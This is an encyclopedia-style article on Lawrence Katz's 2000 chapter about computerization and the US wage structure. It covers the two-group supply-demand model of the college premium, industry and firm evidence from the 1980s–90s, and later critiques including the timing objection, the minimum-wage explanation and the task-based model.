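# Lawrence Katz's 2000 chapter "Technological Change, Computerization, and the Wage Structure"

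## What the chapter argues and the model behind it

*Technological Change, Computerization, and the Wage Structure* (2000), by the American labor economist Lawrence Katz, examines how the spread of computers relates to the widening pay gaps among workers in the United States. The chapter appears on pages 217 to 244 of the MIT Press collection *Understanding the Digital Economy*. "Wage structure" means the pattern of pay differences among workers by education, occupation, experience and position in the pay distribution. By the late 1990s, many economists believed that new technology, especially computers, had widened these differences by favoring educated workers. They called this skill-biased technological change, meaning new technology that leads employers to want more college-educated workers, relative to less-educated ones, at given wages.

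Katz is a professor at Harvard who became editor of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1991. According to a biography on LittleSis, a public database of influential people, he was also chief economist of the US Department of Labor from January 1993 to August 1994.

This account relies on library records, a published review and Katz's 1990s papers on the same question, because the chapter's full text was not accessible.

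### The 1999 conference

The book came out of a conference at the Department of Commerce in Washington on May 25 and 26, 1999. President Clinton had directed the National Economic Council, the White House's economic policy staff, to analyze how the internet and electronic commerce were affecting the economy and to consider what new data and research public and private organizations might undertake. Erik Brynjolfsson and Brian Kahin, the book's editors, list three goals for the conference: to assess existing research, to draw private companies into research that could inform investment and policy, and to better understand the growth of information technology and its social and economic effects. The research agenda is more concrete in *Digital economy conference*, the notice that Farber (1999) sent to a mailing list two months beforehand, which lists a discussion of the need for "new data,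 indicators, and tools" and of where they might come from.

On the second day of the conference, Neal Lane, Clinton's assistant for science and technology, said it was the first public one on measuring the economic and social effects of the digital economy, and that the federal government had sponsored little social science on the subject. The administration wanted to add $366 million to its spending on information technology research, for a total of about $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2000. The new programs included $15 million for research on social and economic implications. Lane asked for empirical work that people of any political persuasion could test and build on, and warned that without it policy would be based on "guesswork, rhetoric, and politics as usual."

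Lane went on to suggest further research on privacy, innovation, technical standards and the "digital divide" between people who use information technology and people who do not. Wages were not on that list, but Kahin and Brynjolfsson put Katz's chapter first in a part of the book called "Employment, Workforce, and Access", directly before a chapter on the digital divide. Katz had better data than most contributors. IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that distributes census and survey data, lists the chapter among works that use the Current Population Survey, the monthly US household survey. That survey had recorded pay and schooling for decades, whereas statistics on online commerce barely existed in 1999. The survey is weaker on technology, because households can report their members' education and earnings but not what equipment their employers bought or how those employers reorganized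 the work around it.

### Why the premium was a puzzle

The college wage premium is how much more college graduates earn than high-school graduates. In the United States it fell during the 1970s, as the large and well-educated baby-boom generation entered the labor market. After 1980 it rose steeply, even though the number of graduates was still growing, and faster than the number of workers without degrees. If nothing else had changed, the growing supply of graduates should have kept pushing the premium down.

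The obvious explanation is therefore a change in demand. When a group's relative pay and relative numbers rise together, employers must want more of that group than before. Katz had already drawn this conclusion with Kevin Murphy, of the University of Chicago, in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (1992). They found that rapid, long-running growth in demand for more-educated workers and for women appeared to be the main cause of the changes in the wage structure.

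The claim that computers raised demand is much less secure than the claim that demand rose. Economists in the 1990s mostly inferred the role of computers by elimination. They estimated how much of the shift came from trade, the movement of jobs between sectors and changes in labor market institutions, found that these couldn't account for all of it, and attributed the rest to technology. Computers fitted the size, breadth and timing of that remainder. But the remainder also included the effects of anything the researchers had failed to measure or measured badly, so the case needed direct evidence on computers. Autor, Katz and Krueger looked for such evidence in *Computing Inequality* (1998), using computerization as their measure of technological change.

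Computers could plausibly have this effect in several ways. A payroll program does arithmetic that clerks used to do, so the firm needs fewer clerks. It also produces figures for analysts and managers to interpret, which makes them more productive. Firms that install computers often reorganize too, and may hand decisions to staff who then need more schooling. Educated people may also learn to use unfamiliar tools faster. If this were the only mechanism, their advantage would fade as the tools became familiar, and the premium would eventually fall back. The other mechanisms could last as long as the technology does.

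### Trade, unions and the minimum wage

Katz also considered explanations other than technology. In *Changes in the Wage Structure and Earnings Inequality*, a long survey of the field from 1999, he and David Autor, an economist at MIT, set out a broader scheme that they call the supply-demand-institutions explanation. It links changes in the relative pay and employment of different groups both to market forces and to the rules and organizations that help set wages, such as the minimum wage and unions.

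Each rival explanation works through a different part of this scheme. Imports of clothing or steel shrink industries that employ many workers without degrees, which reduces demand for those workers. A weaker union movement leaves less-educated workers with less bargaining power, so their pay can fall even when employers want just as many of them. The minimum wage affects pay at the bottom of the distribution, and it lost real value in the 1980s because the federal minimum stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 until 1990 while prices rose by more than 40 percent. Slower growth in the number of graduates raises the premium through supply, without any change in what employers want.

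These explanations also predict different things about employment, which gives researchers a way to tell them apart. Suppose the premium rose only because unions and the minimum wage no longer held up the pay of less-educated workers. Those workers would then have become cheaper, and employers should have hired more of them relative to graduates. If technology was responsible, employers should have moved toward graduates even as graduates became more expensive. Trade should show up as the decline of particular industries, and would do little to explain why a bank or a hospital, which faces almost no import competition, hired a more educated staff. (The test is cleaner on paper than in practice, since all of these things happened in the same decade.)

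Katz and Autor's survey distinguishes the pay gap between groups, such as graduates and non-graduates, from the spread of pay among people with the same schooling and experience, which economists call residual inequality. They allow that this spread may widen because the market pays more for skills that the data do not record, or because institutions that used to standardize pay within jobs and across firms have weakened. A theory of the college premium can therefore be correct and still leave out much of the rise in inequality, because it does not explain why two graduates of the same age came to earn such different amounts.

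### The two-group model

Katz and Murphy's model makes the contest between supply and demand precise. They divide the workforce into college labor, C, and high-school labor, H. People with some college but no degree count partly toward each. Employers combine the two kinds of labor to produce output Y:

Y = [a·C^ρ + b·H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a and b stand for how much each kind of labor contributes, and technology can change them. The number ρ determines how well one kind can substitute for the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is more convenient to work with. It measures how readily employers replace one kind of worker with the other when relative wages change. The smaller σ is, the more a surplus of graduates lowers graduates' pay, because it takes a larger change in relative pay to make employers switch.

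In a competitive labor market each group earns what an additional worker from that group adds to output. Dividing the pay of college labor by the pay of high-school labor and taking logarithms gives

ln(college pay / high-school pay) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(C/H)]

where D = σ·ln(a/b) is an index of relative demand. The left-hand side is the college premium. Comparing one year with the next gives the version that economists use most:

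change in log premium = (1/σ) × (growth of relative demand − growth of relative supply)

The college wage premium rises when demand for college labor grows faster than supply, and falls when supply grows faster. Multiplying the difference between the two growth rates by 1/σ gives the change in the premium.

In an example with invented but realistic numbers, σ is 1.4 and relative demand grows by 3.5 percent a year. If relative supply grows by 2.5 percent a year, the premium changes by (3.5 − 2.5)/1.4, a rise of about 0.7 log points a year. (A log point is 0.01 on the logarithmic scale, which is close to one percent for small changes.) If supply instead grows by 5 percent a year, the premium changes by (3.5 − 5)/1.4, a fall of about 1.1 log points a year. If college graduates start out earning 1.5 times as much as high-school graduates, the ratio after ten years is about 1.61 with the slower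 supply growth and about 1.35 with the faster growth.

Demand grew at the same pace in both periods, and the premium turned from falling to rising only because the supply of graduates grew more slowly. So a rising premium does not by itself prove that technological change sped up. Anyone who cites the arrival of computers and the jump in the premium in the 1980s as evidence must first account for the change in supply. *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* provides empirical support for this concern, showing that movements in the premium over those years were strongly related to fluctuations in the growth of graduate supply.

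Technology still mattered. In the same example, with supply growing at 2.5 percent but no growth in demand, the premium would fall by about 1.8 log points a year. Growth in demand kept graduates' relative pay from falling for decades as their numbers rose. Computers may well have accounted for a large part of that growth in the 1980s, even if some other technology had done so before. Computers could therefore have raised the demand for graduates even if demand did not grow faster once they arrived.

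### What the model leaves open

Because relative demand is not observed, Katz and Murphy assumed that it grew along a straight line and fitted the equation to data from 1963 to 1987. They estimated that a 10 percent rise in the relative supply of college labor lowers its relative pay by about 7 percent, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.4. Their trend term implies that relative demand grew by a little under 5 percent a year, somewhat faster than in the illustration above.

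Twenty-five annual observations are not many, particularly when supply and the assumed trend both rise for most of the period and are hard to tell apart. The estimate also depends on the assumption that earlier schooling decisions fix each year's supply. That seems reasonable for a single year but less so over a generation, since a high premium should lead more people to go to college.

Whether growth in demand appears to have accelerated depends heavily on σ. The table treats the illustration's two periods as if they were data and shows the growth in demand a researcher would infer under three values of σ.

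| Assumed σ | Demand growth inferred when supply grows 5% and the premium falls 1.07 log points a year | Demand growth inferred when supply grows 2.5% and the premium rises 0.71 log points a year | What the researcher would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.9% | 3.2% | Demand slowed down |
| 1.4 | 3.5% | 3.5% | Demand grew steadily |
| 2.0 | 2.9% | 3.9% | Demand sped up |

The same data on wages and numbers of graduates fit three different histories of technology, depending on how easily employers can swap graduates and non-graduates. An economist who believes that employers can do this fairly easily will see an acceleration in the second period, and one who believes that they can hardly do it will see a slowdown. Much of the argument over whether computers brought a break with the past therefore depends on the number used to measure how easily employers can make this swap.

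The demand index also does not identify what caused it to change. Technology and trade both affect it. A cut in the real minimum wage raises the premium without changing demand, so a researcher who uses the equation without allowing for institutions will record the cut as growth in demand for graduates. This is the practical reason Katz and Autor insist on considering institutions alongside supply and demand. The two-group model can establish that the relative demand for educated workers kept rising, but it cannot identify computers as the cause. For that, researchers had to look inside industries and firms.

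### A divide in education or in computer skills?

Larsen (2003), who reviewed *Understanding the Digital Economy* for the *Journal of Documentation*, described Katz's subject rather differently, in a single sentence, as "an income divide based on technological expertise." Larsen links this with the next chapter, in which Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak examine how race, income and gender affect such expertise. Larsen worries that technologies which could reduce inequality will further handicap disadvantaged groups.

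Larsen's version looks like a misreading, or at best a loose paraphrase. Katz's work in the 1990s groups workers by schooling. The two-group model does not distinguish workers by whether they can use a computer, and *Computing Inequality* tries to explain educational wage differentials. Under skill-biased technological change, a college graduate who never uses a computer can still gain, because firms with computers want more of the judgment or management that this graduate offers. A high-school graduate who is good with spreadsheets may gain very little if employers have plenty of such people to choose from. Larsen's version is closer to the digital divide between users and non-users that Lane had described at the conference.

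The two readings overlap. Graduates were more likely to use computers at work, and if employers pay them partly for learning new tools quickly, then some of the education premium is a premium on technological expertise. But the readings imply different remedies. If the shortage were of computer skills, training courses and cheaper internet access would narrow the pay gap fairly soon. If the shortage is of education, the remedy is more college graduates, which takes many years. In the model, with σ at 1.4, the relative supply of graduates has to grow roughly 1.4 percent faster to lower the premium by one log point.

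Larsen also complains that none of the book's articles uses data from later than 1999 and that most of the work they cite dates from the mid-1990s or earlier, so the book misses the collapse of the dot-com companies and the slowdown in technology spending that followed. The publishing schedule made this more or less unavoidable. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, dates the final version of another of the book's chapters to January 10, 2000, two months before technology shares peaked. The omission is serious for a chapter on online retailers but matters less for Katz's question, because the premium moves over decades and a fall in share prices does not change how many graduates there are. Still, the early cutoff meant that Katz could not test whether demand for graduates fell when investment in computers dropped after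 its late-1990s boom.

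## Evidence from industries, workers and firms in the 1980s and 1990s

### Demand for graduates since 1940

The most detailed evidence on computers available to Katz in 1999 came from his own work with Autor and Alan Krueger, a labor economist at Princeton. They studied the period from 1940, when the US census first recorded both schooling and earnings for a national sample, to 1996. Over that period, college graduates' share of all hours worked rose from 6 percent to 28 percent. Their pay advantage over high-school graduates fell sharply in the 1940s, then grew from about 37 percent in 1950 to about 75 percent in 1996.

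To estimate demand, they rearranged the two-group model so that σ is the only number they had to assume:

growth of relative demand = growth of relative wage bill + (σ − 1) × change in log premium

The relative wage bill is the total pay of college labor divided by the total pay of high-school labor. In the 1980s it grew by 4.05 percent a year while the premium rose by 1.51 log points a year. With σ at 1.4, relative demand therefore grew by 4.05 + 0.4 × 1.51, or about 4.65 percent a year. The same calculation gives the figures for the other decades.

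| Period | Change in premium (log points a year) | Growth of relative supply (% a year) | Growth of relative demand (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | −1.86 | 2.35 | −0.25 |
| 1950–1960 | 0.83 | 2.91 | 4.08 |
| 1960–1970 | 0.69 | 2.55 | 3.52 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.74 | 4.99 | 3.95 |
| 1980–1990 | 1.51 | 2.53 | 4.65 |
| 1990–1996 | 0.40 | 1.58 or 2.41 | 2.14 or 2.97 |

(The last row has two figures because the Current Population Survey changed its education question, and the result depends on which 1990 sample serves as the starting point.)

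Demand grew quickly in the 1980s, but the slower growth of supply did more to raise the premium. Between 1960–1980 and 1980–1996, annual supply growth fell by about 1.3 percentage points, while annual demand growth rose by only 0.3. Whether demand growth sped up in the 1980s depends on σ. If σ is 1, it slowed slightly, from 4.25 percent a year in the 1970s to 4.05 percent in the 1980s.

Autor and colleagues also find that demand grew faster after 1970 (about 4 percent a year) than from 1940 to 1970 (about 2.5 percent). They warn that this difference depends on the 1940s, when wartime wage controls and expanding unions compressed pay. Growth averaged 3.8 percent a year from 1950 to 1970, so there is hardly any acceleration if the 1940s are excluded.

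### Shifts within industries

The case for computers is stronger once the totals are split up by industry. Demand for graduates can grow because the economy moves toward industries that already employ many of them, as when a steelworks closes and a hospital expands. It can also grow because an industry changes its own staff, as when an insurer replaces filing clerks with analysts. Import competition should mostly cause the first kind of change, and computers the second. Autor and colleagues separated the two across 140 industries:

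change in graduates' share of jobs = Σ (change in industry's share of jobs × its average graduate share) + Σ (change in industry's graduate share × its average share of jobs)

The first sum is the between-industry part and the second is within-industry skill upgrading. In the 1960s graduates' share of jobs rose by 0.32 percentage points a year, and only 0.09 points of that came from within industries. Most of the rest came from the growth of education and public administration. In the 1970s and 1980s the share rose faster, and about four-fifths of the increase came from within industries.

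Industries can raise their share of graduates without a shift in demand if graduates become relatively cheaper, as they did in the 1970s. In the 1980s, though, most industries raised their share of graduates even as graduates became more expensive, which points to a shift in demand. Adjusted for relative pay, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.4, within-industry demand for graduates grew by 1.9 percent a year in the 1960s, 2.7 percent in the 1970s, 3.4 percent in the 1980s and 2.7 percent in 1990–1996.

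The pattern is sharper in manufacturing. In *Changes in the Demand for Skilled Labor within U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, Berman, Bound and Griliches (1993) divided factory employment into production and nonproduction workers. Between 1979 and 1989, the number of production workers fell by 2.2 million, or 15 percent, while the number of nonproduction workers rose by 3 percent. Most of the shift toward nonproduction workers occurred within 450 narrowly defined industries rather than between them. The trade deficit and the decade's defense buildup, which should have moved jobs between industries, explained only a small part of it. The shift was also strongly correlated with investment in computers and in research and development. Berman and colleagues call technology that saves production labor the most likely explanation in the 1993 draft and the chief one in the version published a year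 later, *Changes in the Demand for Skilled Labor within U.S. Manufacturing*.

Their measure of skill is crude, since it counts a typist as skilled and a toolmaker as unskilled. A rise in skill within an industry also need not come from technology. A firm that sends its assembly work abroad and keeps its designers at home raises the skill level of its industry without installing any computers. An industry may also make several products, some of which need more educated staff than others, so a shift between products could have the same effect. On this last point, Autor and colleagues cite plant-level research by Dunne, Haltiwanger and Troske, who found that most of the change in manufacturing took place within individual plants.

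### Computer use and the hiring of graduates

The next step was to check whether the industries that upgraded fastest were the ones that computerized. In October 1984, 1989 and 1993, the Current Population Survey asked workers whether they directly used a computer with a keyboard and monitor at work. The share who did rose from 25 to 37 to 47 percent. Between 1984 and 1993, it rose from 42 to 70 percent among college graduates and from 19 to 35 percent among workers with only a high-school diploma. The question excludes cash registers, hand-held devices and the microprocessors inside factory machinery, so it measures computer use better in offices than in factories.

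Autor and colleagues then related computers to skill upgrading in four data sets.

| Industries and years | Measure of computers | Link with skill upgrading |
|---|---|---|
| 191 industries, 1979–1993 | Growth in share of workers using a computer, 1984–1993 | 10 points more growth in computer use went with graduates' share of jobs rising 0.15 points a year faster |
| 140 industries, 1960–1996 | Growth in share of workers using a computer, 1984–1993 | 10 points more growth went with graduates' share of pay rising faster by 0.07 points a year in the 1960s, 0.13 in the 1970s, 0.15 in the 1980s and 0.29 in 1990–1996 |
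| 41 mostly private industries, 1960–1990 | Computer investment per worker | Higher investment could account for almost 40 percent of the speed-up in upgrading from the 1960s to the 1970s |
| 450 manufacturing industries, 1959–1989 | Computers' share of total investment | The rising share could account for 36 percent of the speed-up in upgrading from the 1970s to the 1980s |

The link in the first row is large. Graduates' share of jobs rose by 0.36 percentage points a year, and the fitted line implies a rise of just 0.03 in an industry with no growth in computer use. But the number of graduates in the whole economy depended on how many people had gone to college, and most of them would have found work somewhere even without computers, at lower pay. The 0.03 figure therefore doesn't mean that employers overall would have taken on hardly any extra graduates. A comparison across industries shows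 where graduates went, but it can't show what they would have earned in an economy without computers.

The second row shows that industries whose staff took up computers in the 1980s were already upgrading their workers' skills faster than others in the 1960s, before personal computers existed. Some of these industries had mainframes by then, so computers may partly explain even this early link. But computers may not be the cause. The link may equally reflect some lasting feature of those industries, such as a steady flow of new products, that leads them to hire graduates and buy equipment. The link grew stronger in later decades, however, which a fixed feature cannot easily explain.

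Causation could also run the other way, if firms hire graduates for other reasons and then buy them computers. Autor and colleagues tested this with the 41 industries and found that computer investment in the five years before a decade predicted upgrading during that decade. This makes reverse causation less likely, but the investment figures are poor. Government statisticians estimated most industries' computer purchases partly from other indicators, including employment, instead of measuring them directly. Research on individual factories was mixed. Doms, Dunne and Troske found that plants with more educated workers were more likely to adopt factory automation, but that adoption had little connection with later upgrading. In the same plants, the share of investment that went to computers was strongly correlated with upgrading.

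The manufacturing data allowed a direct comparison between computers and trade. Foreign outsourcing predicted upgrading well on its own, but much less well once the regression included computers, and import growth predicted little. The link between computers and upgrading barely changed when each industry was compared with its own past. These results are probably the article's best evidence that computers mattered more than imports, at least in manufacturing.

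*How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the 1997 draft, attributed to computers as much as 30 to 50 percent of the acceleration in demand growth for skilled workers since 1970. Their share of all the growth in demand would be much smaller. The published article states more cautiously that the correlations may not be wholly causal, and that the forces behind upgrading, whatever they were, were concentrated in the most computer-intensive industries.

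### Computers, pencils and individual pay

If computers made workers more productive, computer users might be expected to earn more. Krueger tested this in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (a 1991 working paper, published as a journal article in 1993), using about 13,000 workers from each of the 1984 and 1989 surveys. In 1989 computer users earned 38 percent more per hour than non-users. The gap was 21 percent among workers with the same schooling, experience and other recorded characteristics, and 11 percent among those who also worked in the same detailed occupation and industry.

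The fall from 38 to 11 percent suggests that computer users differed from other workers in many ways, some of which the survey might not have captured. Krueger ran several checks for such differences. People who used a computer only at home earned about 7 percent more than people who used none, while those who used one only at work earned about 18 percent more, so a general aptitude for computers did not seem to explain the gap. Among secretaries, who do fairly similar jobs, computer users earned 9 percent more in 1989. In a separate survey of young high-school graduates, accounting for test scores and school grades made little difference to the estimate. Temporary employment agencies that Krueger telephoned in four cities put typical pay at $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical one without.

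Krueger then estimated how much of the growth in the return to education this premium could explain. An extra year of schooling was associated with 7.6 percent higher pay in 1984 and 8.6 percent in 1989. Controlling for computer use reduced this rise from about one percentage point to about 0.6. Graduates were more likely to use computers, and computer use was spreading, so part of the apparent growth in the return to schooling was a return to using a computer. Depending on the specification, the spread of computers could account for one-third to one-half of the increase.

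All of this assumes that the computer caused the higher pay. One of Krueger's own results should have raised doubts about that. Electronic mail was the computer task with the highest reward, and Krueger's explanation was that senior executives often used it, but executives' high salaries are not due to knowing how to send e-mail.

*The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1997), by John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, made the same point using German data on many kinds of equipment people used at work. The wage premium for computers was very similar to the American one, but there were also large premiums for using calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils, and for sitting down on the job. Almost every adult can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for the skill. People who use pencils at work tend to have desk jobs, and people with desk jobs tend to earn more for reasons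 that the usual controls miss. The same reasons could explain the computer premium, so it is not a reliable estimate of how much using a computer raises wages.

The result undermines the claim that computer skills earned a direct reward of 10 or 15 percent. It also removes the basis for Krueger's estimate of one-third to one-half, which treats the whole premium as an effect of computers. But it doesn't prove that the true reward was zero. The agencies' answers about secretaries don't depend on the regression, although the pay figures are only estimates. Most of the agencies also trained workers on computers at their own expense, which suggests that the skill had some market value.

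The broader argument about demand still holds, because the industry evidence doesn't rely on computer users earning a premium. Higher demand for graduates also raises the pay of those who don't use computers, so two equally able graduates, only one of whom uses a computer, could earn the same even if computers had raised the pay of both. A premium for users is neither necessary nor sufficient for computers to have widened the pay gap between graduates and everyone else. Autor and colleagues also take this view. They treat computers as part of a wider change in how firms organize work, which affects far more people than computer users and technicians.

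Later research on the premium has not restored support for Krueger's interpretation. Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, found in the German survey that the pencil premium had disappeared by 1998/99 but the computer premium had not. This weakens the pencil comparison for later years, but Spitz-Oener still attributes computer users' higher pay to the nature of their jobs, which involved more analytical and interactive work. Handel (2007), in *Computers and the Wage Structure*, tested whether computer-specific skills or greater general skills explained the link between computers and wages, and found little support for either after controlling for other job characteristics.

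### Computers and the organization of firms

Industry averages and individual pay records lack data on individual employers, who decide what equipment to buy and whom to hire. Autor and colleagues cite research on employers by Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson (who co-edited the book containing Katz's chapter) and Lorin Hitt. The three economists surveyed human resource managers at about 400 large US firms in 1995 and 1996, and matched the answers to records of each firm's computer equipment from 1987 to 1994.

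The survey measured skill by managers' ratings, workers' education and the mix of occupations. Its measures of work organization covered self-managing teams, team-building, promotion for teamwork, and whether workers or managers decided the pace and method of work. Firms with more computers than others in their industry tended to have better-educated staff, use more teams and let ordinary workers make more decisions.

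Under the proposed mechanism, a firm that computerizes its billing also collects a detailed history of every customer. This history is useful only if someone can interpret it and has the authority to act on it, for example by refusing credit to a slow payer or designing a new service. The firm therefore gets the most from its computers if it also reorganizes and hires people with more education.

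If that is right, computers and skill should be worth more together than apart, and the three economists tested this by sorting firms into those above and below the middle on each measure. Firms high on both produced over 4 percent more than firms low on both, given the same labor and capital. Firms with many computers and less skilled staff, or the reverse, were less productive than firms that had little of either. This counts against the simplest alternative, that rich or well-run firms just buy more of everything. Such firms might well come out on top, but their existence would not explain why a firm with one ingredient did worse than a firm with neither. (The pattern was weaker for computers combined with reorganized work, where firms with only one of the two did about as well as firms with neither.)

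The survey covered skills and organization only once, at the end of the period, so it cannot show whether computers, teams or educated staff came first. Each manager described one class of worker at a typical site, which may not represent the rest of a large company. If a firm moved its routine work to contractors, or if new specialist firms took over the skilled part, the data would not capture the effect on demand. The study measured staffing and output rather than the pay of graduates and non-graduates, so it relates only indirectly to the college premium.

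The date a firm bought its computers may be a poor guide to when its demand for graduates changed, because reorganization is slow. Reorganization also usually costs more than the machines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied one manufacturer that went through several mistakes and reversals before its new computer-based system worked. It then painted the factory windows black so that competitors could not copy the system.

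## How the argument fared against wage data after 2000

### The timing objection

Timing was part of the case that computers had raised wage inequality. Card and DiNardo's *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (2002) cites the September 1999 manuscript of Katz's chapter for the observation that wage inequality began to rise just a few years after the invention of the microcomputer. By 1999, though, economists had another decade of data, and the timing matched less well because computers were still spreading quickly while wage inequality had almost stopped growing.

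The objection is older than the chapter. Men's college premium rose by nine or ten percentage points between 1979 and 1985 but by only about five over the next ten years, as Mishel, Bernstein and Schmitt reported in *Did Technology Have Any Effect on the Growth of Wage Inequality* (1997). The three economists worked at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with ties to labor unions. They found no marked speed-up in the supply of graduates that could explain the slowdown, so demand must have grown more slowly in years when ever more people used computers at work. (Women's premium rose steadily throughout, which suits the theory better.)

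In the 1999 working-paper version of *Computers and the Wage Structure*, Handel found that the variance of log wages, a measure of the overall spread of pay, rose by about a quarter between 1979 and 1993. Nearly half of that rise came between 1981 and 1983, during a deep recession, whereas computer use rose steadily from 1984 to 1993. Handel also estimated that wages in 1989 would have been very slightly more unequal if people had used computers only as much as in 1984, because pay varied less among computer users than among non-users. But as Handel acknowledges, this method would not attribute to computers any fall in less-educated workers' pay caused by computers replacing them, which is the main channel in Katz's argument.

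The best-known figures are Card and DiNardo's, which compare the hourly pay of workers at the 90th percentile with that of workers at the 10th. The gap grew by 17 percent from 1979 to 1999, and 13 of those 17 points came by 1984. Between 1984 and 1997, the share of workers using a computer on the job doubled to one-half, but the pay gap hardly changed.

A delay between buying computers and reorganizing work can't explain why inequality rose earlier than the theory predicts, since a delay would make it rise later. The use of older machines might explain it. Card and DiNardo cite an estimate that a third of US workers were already in workplaces with access to a mainframe in 1971. Nobody surveyed computer use before 1984, so it may have grown unusually fast just before then.

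Another possible defense is that computers favored educated workers less in the 1990s than they had before. Card and DiNardo attribute this idea to, among others, "Katz, 2000", apparently the published chapter. They reply that without an independent measure of how strongly a technology favors skill, the theory can fit any wage data and merely describes them. This is a fair complaint about the two-group model, which infers demand from the wage changes that supply doesn't explain.

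They also re-estimated that model for men. With data from 1967 to 1990, a 10 percent rise in the relative supply of graduates lowered the premium by 6.4 percent, close to Katz and Murphy's result. When they added the years to 1999, the effect fell to 3 percent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, therefore rose from about 1.6 to about 3.3. The assumption that demand grows along a straight line probably no longer held, since employers' ability to swap graduates for non-graduates is unlikely to have doubled in nine years.

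### Other pay gaps, and the minimum wage

Card and DiNardo tested two versions of the theory. In one, technology raises the pay of groups that use computers more. In the other, it raises the reward for every kind of skill, so all pay gaps between groups should widen. Several gaps fit neither version well.

| Pay gap | What happened | Difficulty for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Narrowed by about 15 percentage points, 1980–1992 | Women used computers more than men overall, but the gap narrowed just as much among college graduates, where men used them more |
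| White and Black workers | Roughly stable in the 1980s and 1990s | White workers earned more and used computers more, so the gap should have widened |
| College and high-school graduates, by age | Nearly doubled among younger men, rose only slightly among older men | Differences in computer use by age were too small to explain this, and among women there were hardly any |
| Engineering or computer science graduates and humanities graduates | Narrowed in the 1980s | The graduates with the strongest computer skills lost ground |

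The theory concerns demand for educated workers in general, so a fall in the relative pay of computer scientists does not refute it. Women's pay could have risen for reasons unrelated to technology. The age pattern is a more serious problem because it has a good alternative explanation. Card and DiNardo describe work by Card and Thomas Lemieux, who found that the premium rose most for the generations in which growth in the supply of graduates had slowed. After they allowed for this, the return to education was about the same in the mid-1990s as in the mid-1970s. This supports the supply side of Katz's model and leaves little for faster technological change to explain.

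Card and DiNardo's preferred explanation for the growth in wage inequality in the early 1980s is the fall in the real value of the minimum wage. In 1979 the most common wage among women with a high-school education was $2.90 an hour, the federal minimum. Over the next five years consumer prices rose by 48 percent and the minimum by only 15 percent. A simple regression on the real minimum wage accounts for over 90 percent of the movement in the gap between high- and low-paid workers from 1973 to 2000.

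The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because both series made one large move in the same few years, when unions were also losing members. It is also hard to see how a lower minimum wage could widen the gap between managers and workers in the middle. Card and DiNardo acknowledge that the minimum wage can't explain every change in the wage structure, and they also list the 1982 recession and the decline of unions as likely causes.

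### Which tasks computers do

The criticism that skill-biased technological change was only a label led to a better theory. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) agreed that the correlation between computers and graduates needed explaining, and tried to explain it by the work that computers can do. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, such as adding up accounts or sorting parts. A task is nonroutine if people can do it but can't fully state the rules, such as persuading a customer or driving through city traffic.

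Their model has routine labor R, nonroutine labor N and computers C, measured by the amount of routine work they do:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production. Because R and C are added together, a computer can replace a routine worker completely. Routine workers therefore cannot earn more than the price of the computing that would do the same work, and their pay falls when computing gets cheaper. Firms then use more routine work in total, but the increase comes from machines. Nonroutine workers become more productive because they have more information, and some routine workers switch to nonroutine jobs.

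A 1 percent fall in the price of computing raises nonroutine pay relative to routine pay by 1/β percent. If β is 0.5, the relative increase is 2 percent, because routine pay falls 1 percent and nonroutine pay rises 1 percent. Computers are not perfect substitutes for clerks, but the argument requires only that they replace routine work more easily than nonroutine work. Graduates gain because they are relatively better at nonroutine work.

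To test this, Autor and colleagues measured what people did at work using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which government examiners rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. They chose five of these scales to represent analytic, interactive, routine cognitive, routine manual and nonroutine manual tasks, and matched them to census and household survey data from 1960 to 1998. Scores are percentiles of the 1960 distribution, so the average for each kind of task in 1960 is 50.

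Between 1970 and 1998, the average score rose by 6.8 points for analytic tasks and 11.5 for interactive ones. It fell by 8.7 points for routine cognitive tasks and 4.3 for routine manual ones, both of which had been growing in the 1960s. The industries that did the most routine work in 1960 later adopted computers fastest. High-school graduates also moved out of routine work in the industries that computerized, so the shift didn't come only from hiring more college graduates.

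One of the tests addresses a weakness in Katz's earlier work with Autor and Krueger, who had found that industries that later computerized were already hiring more graduates in the 1960s. The task measures mostly pass this check. In the 1960s, the industries that later computerized show no significant shift toward nonroutine tasks or away from routine ones, whereas in each later decade they do. (With a broader measure of interactive tasks, a link does show up in the 1960s, so the result depends somewhat on the choice of scales.)

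The article's best-known estimate, given in its abstract, is that the model can explain 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college labor from 1970 to 1998. In the detailed calculations, computers' effect on the mix of occupations alone accounts for 20 to 25 percent of the shift over the whole period. Including changes in the tasks within each occupation, which the data cover only from 1977 to 1991, raises the figure to between 60 and 90 percent for the period from 1980 to 1998.

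The higher range may overstate the effect of computers. The task changes attributed to computers would have raised the college share of employment by 3.7 percentage points a decade, but the task changes that examiners and surveys recorded imply only 2.5. Either something else partly offset the effect of computers or the estimate for computers is too high. Autor and colleagues call these calculations illustrative, and computers' true share could be well below 60 percent.

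### Why the middle lost ground

The task model has an implication that the older theory lacks, which comparing jobs makes clear. A bookkeeper mostly records and calculates. Software can do much of this by following rules, so employers need fewer bookkeepers and can pay less for the work. A manager uses the accounts to decide what to sell and whom to hire, and gets more done when the accounts are fast and cheap, so demand for managers rises.

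A janitor has to work around furniture and people and deal with whatever is on the floor, and no programmer in 2003 could write rules for that. Cheaper computers hardly change the job itself, but they affect janitors' pay indirectly. More productive businesses may pay more for cleaning, which would raise janitors' pay, while people who can no longer find clerical work may compete for the same jobs, which would lower it.

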